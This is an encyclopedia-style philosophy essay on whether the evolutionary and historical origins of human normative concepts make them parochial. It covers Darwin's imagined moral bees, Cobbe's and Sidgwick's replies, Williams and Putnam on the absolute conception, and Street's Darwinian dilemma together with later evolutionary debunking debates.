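# Whether the evolutionary origin of human normative concepts shows them to be parochial

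## The question and the ideas it rests on

People judge actions right or wrong, hold one another to duties, and argue about what someone deserves or has reason to do. These judgements use normative concepts, which are concepts for saying what is good, right, required or supported by reasons, as opposed to what merely is the case. Humans have the normative concepts they do partly because of how their species evolved and their cultures developed, and a different history might have left them with different ones. Some philosophers suspect that this makes the concepts parochial, meaning that they are an accident of one species and have no better claim to guide a life than the concepts another creature might have had instead. Others think that a concept's origin has no bearing on its worth. The worry is about as old as the theory of natural selection, and Charles Darwin himself gave one of its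 best examples.

### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women in such a society would consider it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill the drones. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, as queen bees do, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin attributed the bees' behaviour to natural selection, since killing close relations had been useful to their community.

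Darwin thought such creatures would still have a morality. He held that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. An animal with a good memory keeps going over what it has done. Hunger is strong while it lasts, but it soon passes and is hard to recall vividly afterwards, whereas the social instinct is always present. So an animal that has given in to a passing impulse at the expense of the lasting one looks back with dissatisfaction, and what Darwin calls an "inward monitor" tells it that it would have done better to follow the other. Once the animals have language, the opinion of the community also influences them, and habit strengthens all of this. Darwin thought this was enough to give an animal the thought that it *ought* to have followed one course and not the other.

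The mechanism works the same way whatever the lasting instinct drives the creature to do. A creature with human social instincts will reproach itself for abandoning a friend, and one with a worker bee's instincts will reproach itself for sparing a brother. Darwin compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals have to some degree, though they admire widely different things. His bees and humans therefore share the idea of duty but differ about what it requires.

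### Cobbe's objection and Sidgwick's defence

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish moral philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, replied that same spring in *Darwinism in Morals* (1871; collected in *Frances Power Cobbe*, edited by Alison Stone). Cobbe believed that conscience gives us knowledge of a moral law that is the same for every intelligent being. If Darwin was right, she wrote, the moral sense was only the "provincial prejudice" of one small planet, and better-informed people on Mars might smile at it. The human idea of justice would be "all our own" and might mean nothing to any other mind in the universe.

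Cobbe accepted that duties vary with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compared morality to geometry. A triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height everywhere, but we have to measure a particular field to learn whether the theorem applies to it. In the same way, she thought, moral principles stay fixed while their application varies. She would not accept that the principles themselves might have been different, and she thought the example of the bees would require this, because benevolence, however broadly understood, could not cover what the workers do to the drones.

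Cobbe also doubted that Darwin's mechanism produces a conscience at all. Someone who tries hard to save a friend in an accident at sea, and by bad luck causes his death, will feel regret, perhaps terrible regret, but any sensible onlooker will tell her not to blame herself. If she instead deliberately withheld the means of saving him out of jealousy, and nobody could ever find out, Cobbe thought she might feel little regret but would feel remorse for the rest of her life. The return of a lasting instinct after a passing one explains something like regret, the feeling of a person who stayed up talking and wishes she had slept, but it does not obviously explain remorse.

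If that objection succeeds, Darwin's bees do not have the idea of duty, and the example no longer shows two species sharing it. Darwin had a possible reply, since his mechanism also includes sympathy and the blame of the community, and a creature that has learned to see itself as its neighbours do is closer to remorse than one that only compares its impulses. It is unclear whether this reply works in a case where discovery is impossible. Cobbe's appeal to history is much weaker. She maintained that no people had ever come to feel that a useful killing was a duty, and supported this with second-hand remarks about the Fuegians and the Chinese. Even if accurate, these remarks would be weak evidence about creatures with other instincts.

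In a letter of 14 April 1871, Emma Darwin told Cobbe that her husband thought the principle of acting for the good of the community would still prevail even among moral bees. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who held that the right action is whichever most promotes the general happiness, took the same view in his 1872 review of Cobbe. According to Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*, Sidgwick read Darwin as making the innocuous claim that different circumstances call for different actions to advance the general happiness, while the basic principle is the same for bees and people. Sidgwick added that a superior bee would surely look for a "milder solution" to its population problem. Darwin quoted this remark in his second edition but doubted it, because human societies had so often solved the same problem by killing infant girls.

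The defence works only for someone who already thinks that morality comes down to the general welfare. Cobbe did not think so, and she took a bee that murders for the good of the hive as proof that the useful and the right are different. A decade later the science writer Arabella Buckley offered another reply, which Stone finds more satisfactory. Buckley wrote that ants are devoted to the community but have no sympathy for one another as individuals, whereas among vertebrates concern for the group grows out of sympathy for particular others. Human consciences would therefore hold people back from sacrificing their siblings. But this reply comes close to conceding Cobbe's point, because a conscience without sympathy for individuals seems to differ from the human one in its principles, not only in how it applies them.

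### Concepts and beliefs, role and extension

The three of them were partly at cross purposes, and a few distinctions help to see where.

A normative belief is a belief that contains a normative concept. The beliefs that one ought to repay help and that one ought to kill one's brothers differ in content, but both contain the concept *ought*. Denying that one ought to kill one's brothers requires this concept just as much as affirming it does.

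A concept's normative role is its function in guiding action and licensing praise and blame. Its extension is the set of things it truly applies to. Darwin's bees have a concept with the same role as human duty, since it guides what they do and makes them reproach themselves and, presumably, one another. But the story is compatible with several extensions. Perhaps the bees' concept and the human one apply to exactly the same acts, and the bees (or the humans) are badly mistaken about which acts those are. Perhaps, as Sidgwick thought, both species are right, because duty is always whatever serves the general happiness and the hive's circumstances are unusual. Or perhaps the bees' concept applies to killing drones and the human one does not. In that case, a bee who says the killing is a duty and a human who says it is not are both speaking truly and do not contradict each other.

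Cobbe's phrases do not distinguish these possibilities. A Martian who smiles at human prejudices thinks humans have false beliefs about something Martians understand better. If the human idea of justice means nothing to any other intelligent being, the problem is the idea itself, and correcting people's opinions about justice will not solve it.

The case also looks different for thin and thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as *good* and *ought*, evaluate with very little description, while thick ones, such as *chaste* and *honourable*, evaluate and describe at once. Cobbe called the workers' acts murders and assassinations, words that both describe the acts and condemn them. A bee might have her own word of praise for the prompt and proper removal of a drone, with no human equivalent. Thick concepts are tied to particular ways of living, so it is not surprising that they are local. It is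 harder to say whether *ought* is local, because a human being can apparently translate it straight into the bees' language.

These arguments rest on a disagreement about what, if anything, makes normative judgements true. Realists about value hold that some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. Cobbe was a realist who took God to be the source of the moral law. Constructivists hold that truths about reasons depend on what follows from an agent's own evaluative standpoint, so a bee's reasons might really differ from a woman's. Expressivists hold that normative judgements express attitudes or plans. Nihilists hold that there are no normative truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes nihilism from scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths even if there are any. Cobbe moved from scepticism to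 nihilism without comment when she argued that conscience might point in any direction and then concluded that on Darwin's system there is really no right or wrong.

### What the origin of a belief can show

A genealogy is an account, historical or idealised, of how people came to hold a belief or use a concept. Darwin's story of the inward monitor is one, and so is Friedrich Nietzsche's story that Christian morality grew out of the resentment of the weak. To debunk a belief or concept is to use such an account to discredit it.

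The standard objection to debunking is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which treats the cause of a belief as a reason against it. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not refute those views. To do that, a critic has to find fault with Marx's reasons. William Boyd Dawkins came close to committing the fallacy in *Darwin on the Descent of Man* (1871), a review of Darwin's book. If human faculties are merely modified animal ones, he wrote, most earnest people will have to give up the motives for a noble life as "founded on a mistake", and the moral sense will turn out to be an instinct like those of ants and bees. Even if the moral sense is such an instinct, it does not follow that those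 motives are mistaken.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick noted that writers on both sides often assume that a moral faculty which developed out of something else is untrustworthy, and that an original one would be reliable. He found no foundation for either assumption, since every faculty has some cause, and having a known cause does not in itself make a faculty more prone to error.

That is right, but some causes do matter. Someone who learns that she settled what to believe by flipping a coin ought to become less confident in her belief. Kahane calls a process "off track" when it does not track the truth, and he analyzes debunking arguments as having two premises. The causal premise is that an off-track process explains a person's belief and no truth-tracking process contributed to it. Einstein's beliefs about physics would not meet this premise merely because he might never have taken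 up physics had he been a better musician. The epistemic premise is that the process is in fact off track with respect to the matter in question. Together, the premises imply that the belief is unjustified, at least once the person knows about its origin.

A debunking argument can undermine the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose someone believes that a room is at twenty degrees because the thermometer reads twenty, and then finds that the needle is stuck. She has lost her grounds, but the room may well be at twenty degrees. A second, working thermometer that reads twelve would be evidence that her belief is false. As Kahane points out, debunking arguments also don't support the opposite belief, and the beliefs on both sides of a dispute may come from processes that don't track the truth.

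A person with a debunked belief can usually look for better reasons, but in ethics there may be none to find. Many evaluative beliefs rest on others, but some rest only on intuition. It is hard to see, for example, what further principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. An explanation that discredits the intuition leaves such a belief without support. The contemporary philosopher Sharon Street has made a correspondingly large-scale argument from evolution against realism. In the preface to *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) set aside the origin of the moral faculty on the ground that all ethical reasoning assumes that there is something right to do and that people can know what it is. Given that assumption, the history hardly matters, but a debunker disputes that people can know what is right.

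### The question about concepts

Human beings acquired their normative concepts through a contingent history, and creatures with a different history might have had concepts with the same role but a different extension. The question is whether this gives us a reason to think that the human concepts have no better claim than the others to settle how to live. The history alone cannot give us that reason, just as it cannot show a belief to be unjustified without the epistemic premise. A further premise has to connect a concept's origin with a defect in it.

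Kahane's two steps do not provide that premise, because they concern beliefs, which are true or false and held on good or bad grounds. The concept *ought* is neither true nor false, and nobody holds it on evidence. Astronomers gave up the belief that the sun orbits the earth but kept the concept of an orbit, which they needed to say what was wrong with the old belief. Similarly, someone who comes to think that evolution alone explains her conviction that she owes more to her family than to strangers may drop the conviction and still ask what she owes to each. Even if she suspended all her beliefs about duty, the question of what duty requires would still make sense to her.

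So even a completely successful argument against moral beliefs might leave moral concepts unchanged, which could still be a problem if those concepts differ between species. Suppose a woman and one of Darwin's bees each discard every opinion that instinct gave them about killing brothers, and start again with perfect care. If their concepts have the same extension, they are inquiring into the same thing. If not, each could form only true beliefs and they would still disagree about what to do with the drones.

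## What it would mean for a concept to be parochial

Cobbe feared that, if Darwin was right, the human idea of justice would belong to humans alone. That could mean that humans would never have had the idea if their history had gone differently, that no other creature could understand it, that others could understand it but would have no use for it, or that it is no better than whatever idea others have in its place. "Parochial" can mean any of these, and a writer can easily argue for one and then write as if they had established another.

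### Four senses of the word

A concept is contingent in origin if a different history would have left us without it. It is limited in uptake if only creatures like us could grasp it, and limited in point if only creatures like us would need it. It is unprivileged if nothing favours it over a rival for the same role. "Creatures like us" can cover one culture, all human beings, or every social animal with a good memory, so anyone who calls a concept limited should say which group they mean.

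The concept of a prime number (a whole number above one that is divisible only by one and itself) is contingent in origin. Most people who have ever lived probably did without it, and humanity as a whole might have too. But any creature that can count and share things out equally could learn it. It also has an advantage over at least one close rival, the concept that counts one as a prime. Mathematicians used to disagree about whether to include one, and they eventually excluded it, largely because every larger whole number then breaks down into primes in exactly one way. If one were a prime, six would be two times three, but also one times two times three, one times one times two times three, and so on, and mathematicians of any species could understand why to avoid this.

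The concept "poisonous to humans" is limited in point, since it is of little use to anyone who has no humans to feed. Similarly, humans have the concept of being poisonous to dogs because they keep dogs. But a Martian chemist could work out which mushrooms are poisonous to humans, and she would be just as right as a human in saying that the death cap is one of them. Putnam's (2001) *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* makes the general point that even if some creatures have no need of a concept, it does not follow that judgements involving it are true only in the social world of those who do.

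Even very basic concepts may have a point only for some kinds of creature. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, borrows Michael Dummett's example of intelligent trees that can observe the world but never act on it. Humans need the concept of causation because they want to change things, can intervene, and live in a world that lends itself to causal reasoning. The trees cannot intervene, so the concept would be pointless for them. Few people would conclude from this that causation is a human prejudice.

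Colour concepts seem to be available only to some creatures. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), held that *green* would not be available to every competent observer of the world, since a creature with different eyes, or none, might have nothing like it. He still thought people plainly know that grass is green. Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992), doubted that colours are even this local. He cited Jonathan Westphal's proposal that a surface is green, roughly, when it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. Martians with the right instruments could then sort green things from the rest as well as any human. It is less clear that they would have grasped the concept, since they might still have no idea how green things look.

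There is a similar gap with thick ethical concepts. Williams thought that an outsider cannot learn how a community will apply such a concept to new cases if she treats it as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. She has to see, in imagination, what the members care about when they use it, though she need not care about it herself. So outsiders may understand a thick concept that they would never use in their own voice, and even recognise that what the members say with it is true. Williams compared this to a school where the pupils call a building "Weeds" and only members of the school may properly use the name. An outsider can't say that Robertson is at Weeds, but she can report that Smith said so and add that Smith was right.

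The legal concept of an adult is probably the clearest case of an unprivileged concept. Japan lowered its age of majority from twenty to eighteen in 2022. A legislature has to draw the line somewhere, and there are good reasons not to draw it at six or forty, but there is little reason to prefer eighteen to nineteen. Courts correctly counted a nineteen-year-old as a minor under the old rule and correctly count one as an adult under the new rule. Nobody thinks the courts are mistaken about who is an adult because the line could have been drawn elsewhere. It would be more disturbing to learn that *ought* is like this, because people who wonder what they ought to do don't usually think they are asking where their community happened to draw a line.

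A concept may also be unprivileged without being contingent. If natural selection was bound to give every social species a concept that marks outsiders as acceptable targets, that would be no reason to use the concept. Similarly, if Darwin was right that any sufficiently intelligent social animal would arrive at the idea of duty, the idea is less accidental than Cobbe feared, but this wouldn't show whether the bees or humans should be guided by it.

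### What any investigator could reach

Williams also described the opposite extreme from limited uptake, a picture of the world built from concepts that investigators of any kind could come to share. He first developed this idea in a 1978 study of Descartes. Cottingham explains in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025) that Williams started from the thought that knowledge is "of what is there anyway", whether or not anyone knows it. Descartes relied on God to guarantee that human reason can reach such a reality. Williams thought the guarantee failed, and turned to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that human opinion tends in the long run towards a view free of individuals' accidental limitations.

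It is hard to say what this reality is. If we describe the world as containing stars, grass and tables, we only repeat our own beliefs. If we try to think of it before any description, we have nothing to think about. Williams proposed that we select those of our beliefs that represent the world in a way that depends as little as possible on our own perspective. He called the resulting picture the absolute conception of the world. Investigators very different from us might arrive at it. It should also help us explain how we came to have it and how other creatures come to have more local pictures. A physicist's account of light would presumably belong to it. Greenness would not, but the account of light, together with the biology of the eye, would help explain why grass looks green to humans.

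Williams thought that ethical concepts fall outside the absolute conception because of how agreement in ethics would be best explained. If investigators converge on a theory in physics, the best explanation may be that things are as the theory represents them. Williams allowed that human beings might one day generally agree about ethics, but he thought that no such explanation of their agreement would be correct.

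Williams's argument rests on a comparison with colour. Members of a society apply their thick concepts in response to the facts, and Williams was willing to say that they often know that someone is a coward or that an act is brutal. In this respect, their judgements are like seeing that grass is green. But a scientific account of colour vision shows how our eyes give us reliable information about physical surfaces. We already assumed that they did, so learning the account gives us no reason to change our colour judgements. A social-scientific account of why a society has the concept of chastity will show at most that the concept helps people find their way around some social world, which is true of the concepts of any society that isn't falling apart. Once people start to reflect, they want to know whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others, and the account doesn't help them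 answer that question.

To answer, they would have to use thin concepts such as *right*, and Williams thought facts about the world do not guide the use of these in the same way. He could find no convincing account of how reflective people's beliefs might track truths about what is right. Anyone who believes in such truths has to explain why so many people have missed them, and Williams thought there were too many credible explanations of ethical differences that don't involve error.

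Williams did not think that this made ethics second-rate. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Williams (2000) calls it a mistake to suppose that concepts are superior to more local ones because anyone could potentially adopt them and find them useful. An account of the world in terms that any alien could share would be of little use for understanding human activities, or for getting on with most of them. In the earlier book, he also allowed that facts about human nature might in principle show one kind of ethical life to be best for human beings, though he doubted that they would. If they did, the concepts belonging to that life would be limited in point, but humans would have good reason to prefer them to the alternatives.

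### Putnam's objection

Putnam objected that Williams could not explain absoluteness without relying on something that, by his own account, was not absolute. To know whether humans and Martians have converged on a claim, we have to know what each believes, which requires interpreting what they say. Williams held that meaning and reference are not reducible to physics, and he took seriously W. V. Quine's and Donald Davidson's arguments that there is no fully determinate fact about what people's thoughts are about. If those arguments are right, whether humans and Martians have converged depends on how we choose to interpret them. Someone using only physics could predict the marks and noises that scientists make, but she couldn't say that they described anything. Putnam concluded that the absolute conception would be absolute only from our local perspective, a claim that even Richard Rorty,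 who rejected the idea of an absolute conception, might accept.

Williams replied that scientists can use words that refer to things without including a theory of reference in their physics. Putnam answered that if physics is to be absolute, physicists' words must objectively refer, so at least one notion about meaning has to be absolute too. He was assuming, as he acknowledged, that the absolute conception was meant as a complete description of the world. If it describes only those parts that investigators of every kind could describe alike, Williams can leave reference out of it without denying that words refer. But then falling outside the absolute conception is no great criticism of a concept, since reference would fall outside too, and hardly anyone regards reference as an oddity of the human species. A modest version of Williams's contrast between science and ethics seems to survive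 the objection. Even from our own perspective, we can cite the planets in explaining why astronomers agree about them, and it is hard to find anything in ethics that would explain agreement in the same way.

### From contingent to parochial

The concept of a prime number is contingent in origin, but it isn't limited in uptake, and a good reason favours it over its rival. So a concept's contingent origin does not by itself make it parochial in the other senses. In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2017) holds that the concepts we use to value and prescribe are historically contingent and that we could have had others. He then asks what it would mean for some of them to be better than others for guiding action, which their contingency does not settle.

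Williams went further and argued that people need not find the contingency troubling. His example was the victory of liberal ideas over the hierarchical ones of the old European order. The liberals did not win an argument on terms that both sides accepted, because the ideas of freedom and reason that they appealed to were themselves part of the change. Williams thought this would disappoint only someone who imagined herself as a detached mind choosing among all possible outlooks, though the history that produced her outlook also produced her. This is a good reply for someone comfortable with her concepts, but it does less for someone torn between them and an alternative she takes seriously. Williams admitted that such a person needs reasons.

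Someone who wants to criticize normative concepts because of their origin can supply the missing premise in several ways, which lead to different conclusions. Queloz distinguishes some of these ways.

- The process that gave us the concept would have done so whether or not anything fell under it. This is a reason to doubt that anything does, unless there is independent evidence.
- People cannot use the concept without committing themselves to something false. Chemists who spoke of phlogiston assumed that there was such a substance, and on some accounts a person who uses a slur presupposes that its targets are contemptible.
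- Good concepts follow divisions that exist in the world before anyone classifies it, and our normative concepts do not.
- A different history would have given us a rival concept with the same role and a different extension, and nothing favours ours. With this premise the concept is unprivileged.
- The concept serves a need that we would reject if we recognised it.
- The concept serves a need that only creatures with human concerns, capacities and circumstances have. This makes it limited in point. To go further, the critic has to explain why that should matter to the creatures who do have the need.
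- Human societies with different histories have ended up with different normative concepts, and no amount of reflection would bring them together.
- A concept has authority over a life only if every rational creature, whatever its history, would have to accept it. Given this premise, contingency does most of the damage on its own. Constructivists and expressivists have reason to reject it, and so did Williams.

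Most recent writers on debunking have focused on whether the processes that shaped human thought were sensitive to the truth, and have mostly treated this as a problem for beliefs.

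## The evolutionary argument against moral beliefs

The best-known argument of this kind is a dilemma for realists about value. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the evaluative truths they believe in. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong. If realists answer that selection led our ancestors towards the truth, they are making a claim about human evolution that Street thinks is a poor one. She recommends that we give up realism but keep our values.

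Someone who rejects realism can still think that people can be mistaken about value. For example, a man who thinks strangers deserve worse treatment may be wrong by the standard of his own other values.

### How selection could shape a judgement

An animal that took danger as a reason to approach would walk off cliffs and seek out its predators, and it would leave few descendants to inherit that tendency. Street infers that selection must have strongly influenced what our ancestors valued. As evidence, she lists six judgements that she takes to be common across times and cultures, and gives a reversed version of each.

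| Widespread judgement | Reversed judgement |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason for it. | That is a reason against it. |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it. | That is a reason not to do it. |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers than to our own children. |
| If someone treats me well, I have a reason to do the same for them. | I have a reason to harm them. |
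| Altruism is a reason to admire and reward a person. | Altruism is a reason to condemn and punish a person. |
| If someone deliberately harms me, I have a reason to avoid them or want them punished. | I have a reason to seek them out and reward them. |

If the reversed judgements were the common ones, we would have strong evidence that selection had done little to shape our values. Since they are not, Street uses biology to explain the judgements we do make. Creatures that valued their own survival survived more often. Kin selection, the process by which genes spread when their carriers help relatives who share them, would favour care for one's family. She explains the last three judgements by reciprocal altruism, the theory that animals can gain by helping those who help them back. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel that grooming or shared food calls for something in return.

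On Street's account, selection acted on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are simpler than opinions. They are wordless pulls towards a response, like a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks. After language and reflection developed, people put many of these pulls into words and endorsed them, though they can also resist them. Street does not suppose that genes carry opinions, and whether someone accepts that one ought to repay help probably depends far more on upbringing than on genes. Her premise is only that if the pulls had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too, in loosely corresponding ways.

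Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If humans had evolved like lions, men might feel that the situation demanded such killings, and women might not hold the killings against them. If we had evolved like bonobos, we would see occasions for sex with all sorts of partners in all sorts of circumstances. If we had evolved like social insects, we might devote ourselves to the community and think our own survival good only when it was useful to others. Darwin had already imagined insects with a conscience. Street asks what entitles a realist to think that our moral beliefs are right and those of these creatures are wrong.

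### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

A realist might answer that selection had no connection with evaluative truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and leaving the course to the wind and tides. The boat could reach Bermuda only by luck, and there are so many possible sets of values that it would take a great deal of luck for ours to match the truth. Most of our evaluative judgements would then probably be false. Street finds this far-fetched and takes it as a reason to reject realism about value.

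But people have thought hard about how to live for thousands of years and have abandoned many opinions that came naturally to them. Street accepts that this reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it can bring them closer to the realist's truths. We can criticise one evaluative judgement only by relying on others. Someone who stops favouring her own nation may do so because she thinks that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, but that judgement was also shaped by earlier ones. If nearly all the judgements we started with were wrong, the ones we use to correct them are unreliable too.

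Street thinks science avoids this problem, even though scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, because they start from different kinds of belief. An ancestor who failed to notice a cliff or a predator was likely to die, so selection favoured roughly true beliefs about such things.

A realist might still say that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics, which didn't help our ancestors reproduce. Street replies that grasping independent evaluative truths would take a sophisticated and specialised ability, and that such abilities don't arise by accident, any more than a fully developed eye does. If general intelligence already included a simple form of the ability, realists still have to explain where that came from.

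This reply is weaker against a realist who thinks we need only ordinary reasoning, the kind we use to notice an inconsistency or an arbitrary distinction. But ordinary reasoning needs premises, and a bee that reasoned carefully from its own premises might only reach a more consistent version of hive morality. Whether people can do better depends on whether at least some of their starting judgements were sound, or came from somewhere other than selection.

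### If selection favoured true judgements

Street thinks realists do better to claim a connection between evolution and normative truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her in correspondence that humans may owe their success to an ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street calls this the tracking account. On this view, our ancestors judged that they should care for their children because it was true, and recognizing such truths helped them survive and reproduce.

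She prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. A reflex pulls a hand back from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. Each mechanism links a circumstance with a response that tends to help the organism. Evaluative judgements do the same thing in a different way. When someone takes a favour as a reason to return it, the judgement links being helped with helping back. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgement was true.

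Street argues that an explanation without independent evaluative truths is better science because it is simpler and clearer. A realist who says we evolved to notice such truths has to explain why noticing them would help. The benefit of noticing a fire is obvious, but many truths are useless to a given animal, such as truths about electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and a normative truth that causes nothing cannot injure anyone as a fire or a predator can.

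The adaptive link account also explains more of what people think. Many people are inclined to think they have reason to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, but nobody is inclined to think that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. A defender of tracking can say that both judgements are false, but that doesn't explain why people make only the first. The adaptive link account can explain this, because favouring one's own group probably helped our ancestors to reproduce and screaming at purple things would not have.

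Some realists hold that evaluative facts are natural facts, and natural facts can affect survival. Street replies that the problem returns when we ask how anyone knows which natural facts are the evaluative ones. We have to consult our evaluative judgements to find out, and it is hard to see how correct beliefs about such an obscure matter could have benefited our ancestors.

Pain may be the realist's best example, since it seems bad for the sufferer whatever anyone thinks about it. Street considers two accounts of pain. On the first, pain is a sensation that a creature could in principle enjoy. If a drug made a patient with a broken leg enjoy it, it is hard to see why the sensation itself would give him a reason to stop it. On the second, a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feels some pull to end it, so its badness depends partly on that attitude. A realist could agree that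 pain always involves this attitude and still hold that such sensations are bad for those who have them, independently of what anyone values. Street would presumably ask how we came to know that.

### Whether the evolutionary story is true

Street argues only that realists are in trouble if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, point out that much of the argument's urgency comes from the impression that science has established those facts, and they doubt that it has.

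They suspect that Street chose convenient examples. Many people now believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations, and it is hard to see how either belief would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Other beliefs would have helped but are not widespread, such as the belief that one may kill one's stepchildren. Street can answer that culture and reflection have led people away from their basic tendencies, but then she needs independent evidence that those tendencies exist.

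Levy and Levy think this evidence is weak. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, much faster than natural selection works. They report that most scientists and philosophers in the area think culture has shaped the content of moral norms far more than biology has.

The biological models also predict less than Street needs. According to Hamilton's rule, the central result in the theory of kin selection, a tendency to help relatives can spread when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is the genetic relatedness of the two animals, *B* is the benefit to the one that receives help and *C* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. When the benefit is smaller than that, the theory can predict conflict even between parents and their offspring, so it doesn't imply that animals will generally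 help their family. The models also describe only behaviour. A bird can feed its chicks without believing that it ought to, and the models don't explain why humans have the belief as well.

Levy and Levy also doubt that the judgements are universal. Nearly every society forbids some kinds of incest and some kinds of harm, but societies disagree about which relatives and which victims the rules cover. When economists had people in many societies divide contested goods, the offers people made and accepted varied substantially. Perhaps every society forbids harming people indiscriminately, but intelligent people might have worked that rule out for themselves, much as people in hot places learn to cover their heads.

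Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, answers with a model from Chandra Sripada. On this model, selection gave humans a general ability to acquire norms, and biases that make some norms more likely to catch on than others. Dale's main example is the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in groups. Nobody told them to avoid romance with one another, but they very rarely married or had sex with members of their own group. Dale suggests that people have an innate aversion to sex with those they grew up with. This aversion usually keeps them from having sex with close relatives, but in the kibbutz it applied to people who weren't related. Culture then determines the details, so some Bedouin groups encourage marriage between first cousins while other societies forbid marriage within the whole tribe.

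Levy and Levy note that researchers have questioned the kibbutz evidence, and Dale concedes that his reading of it is somewhat controversial. His other cases are at least suggestive. A survey of 78 cultures found that meat attracts taboos far more often than any other food, which makes sense if people have inherited a wariness of a food that easily carries disease. Dale also rejects the comparison with covering one's head, because people often benefit in the short run from harming others and so would be less likely to work out for themselves that they should avoid it.

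Although the model allows this much variation, Dale says evidence could count against it. If unrelated cultures had taboos about entirely different things, there would be no reason to suppose a shared bias. A taboo found only among neighbouring peoples doesn't support one either. His example is Aboriginal Australian rules against being alone with one's mother-in-law.

His defence weakens Street's argument. Dale agrees with Levy and Levy that if selection had made people feel that particular situations demand particular responses, moral norms would be more uniform than they are. The biases he attributes to selection have less content, such as warmth towards a person who has been kind, and it takes a culture to turn them into the belief that one ought to return a kindness. So he defends only the claim that selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. He also allows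 that other influences may have operated at the most basic level. If so, selection might not have contaminated all the tools of reflection. This somewhat helps realists such as William FitzPatrick and David Copp, who think that people can reason their way towards moral truths despite the influence of selection.

Street could reply that the other influences had no more to do with the truth than selection did. She says her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian" and could be constructed for any cause that has shaped our values deeply enough. Levy and Levy doubt that it would work for culture, because people who learn from one another may be sensitive to evidence and consistency, as they are in science. This seems optimistic about ethics, because a consistent morality can still be mistaken, and realists and Street disagree about what could count as evidence of moral truth. But if culture was the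 main influence on our moral beliefs, they are accidents of particular societies more than of our species.

### How much the argument undermines

Many moral philosophers use evolution more narrowly, to discredit some moral opinions but not others. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that natural selection gave people a horror of close-range violence, which our ancestors knew well, but not of killing by pulling a lever. The utilitarian Peter Singer asks why it should matter morally that a way of killing was already possible a million years ago. Both conclude that the intuition against pushing carries little weight, and that this favours utilitarianism.

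Kahane argues that these selective uses are incompatible with the global argument against realism. Greene and Singer need some moral judgements to escape debunking, such as the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. It is hard to see why these judgements would be exempt, since selection may well have shaped our concern for other people's lives too. Kahane also points out that selective debunkers presuppose an objective truth about ethics. If what is right depends on our own attitudes, as Street thinks, selection could not have made those attitudes mistaken as a whole.

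The global argument may also go too far. It includes the principle that we should not hold a belief if our evidence suggests that it comes from an unreliable source. This principle is itself a normative claim about what to believe, and evolution presumably influenced our sense of what counts as good evidence too. If evolution discredits our moral beliefs, it may also discredit this principle, and then the argument undermines itself. Levy and Levy suggest a way to distinguish beliefs about evidence from moral beliefs. An ancestor who took falling temperatures as a reason to expect bad weather, and stored food, benefited because falling temperatures really are such a reason. Street welcomes extending the argument to reasons for belief. She thinks her dilemma also counts against realism about those reasons, and an antirealist about them can keep using the principle.

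Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, restates the argument so that it depends less on the details of human evolution. Koon assumes only that whatever innate moral instincts people have evolved mainly for some purpose other than producing true moral beliefs. Koon sees an emerging consensus that this purpose was cooperation. On this version of the argument, if moral realism is true and we cannot independently check our moral beliefs, the origin of these instincts is evidence that the beliefs are unreliable, and we are not justified in holding them.

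Koon treats the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well we can judge a subject. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you can use what you know about drugs to decide how worried to be, but you cannot reassure yourself by redoing the sums. Likewise, realists cannot defend their moral intuitions by appealing to those same intuitions. Koon thinks this also rules out third-factor replies, which rely on a moral assumption to explain why evolved beliefs would match the moral facts.

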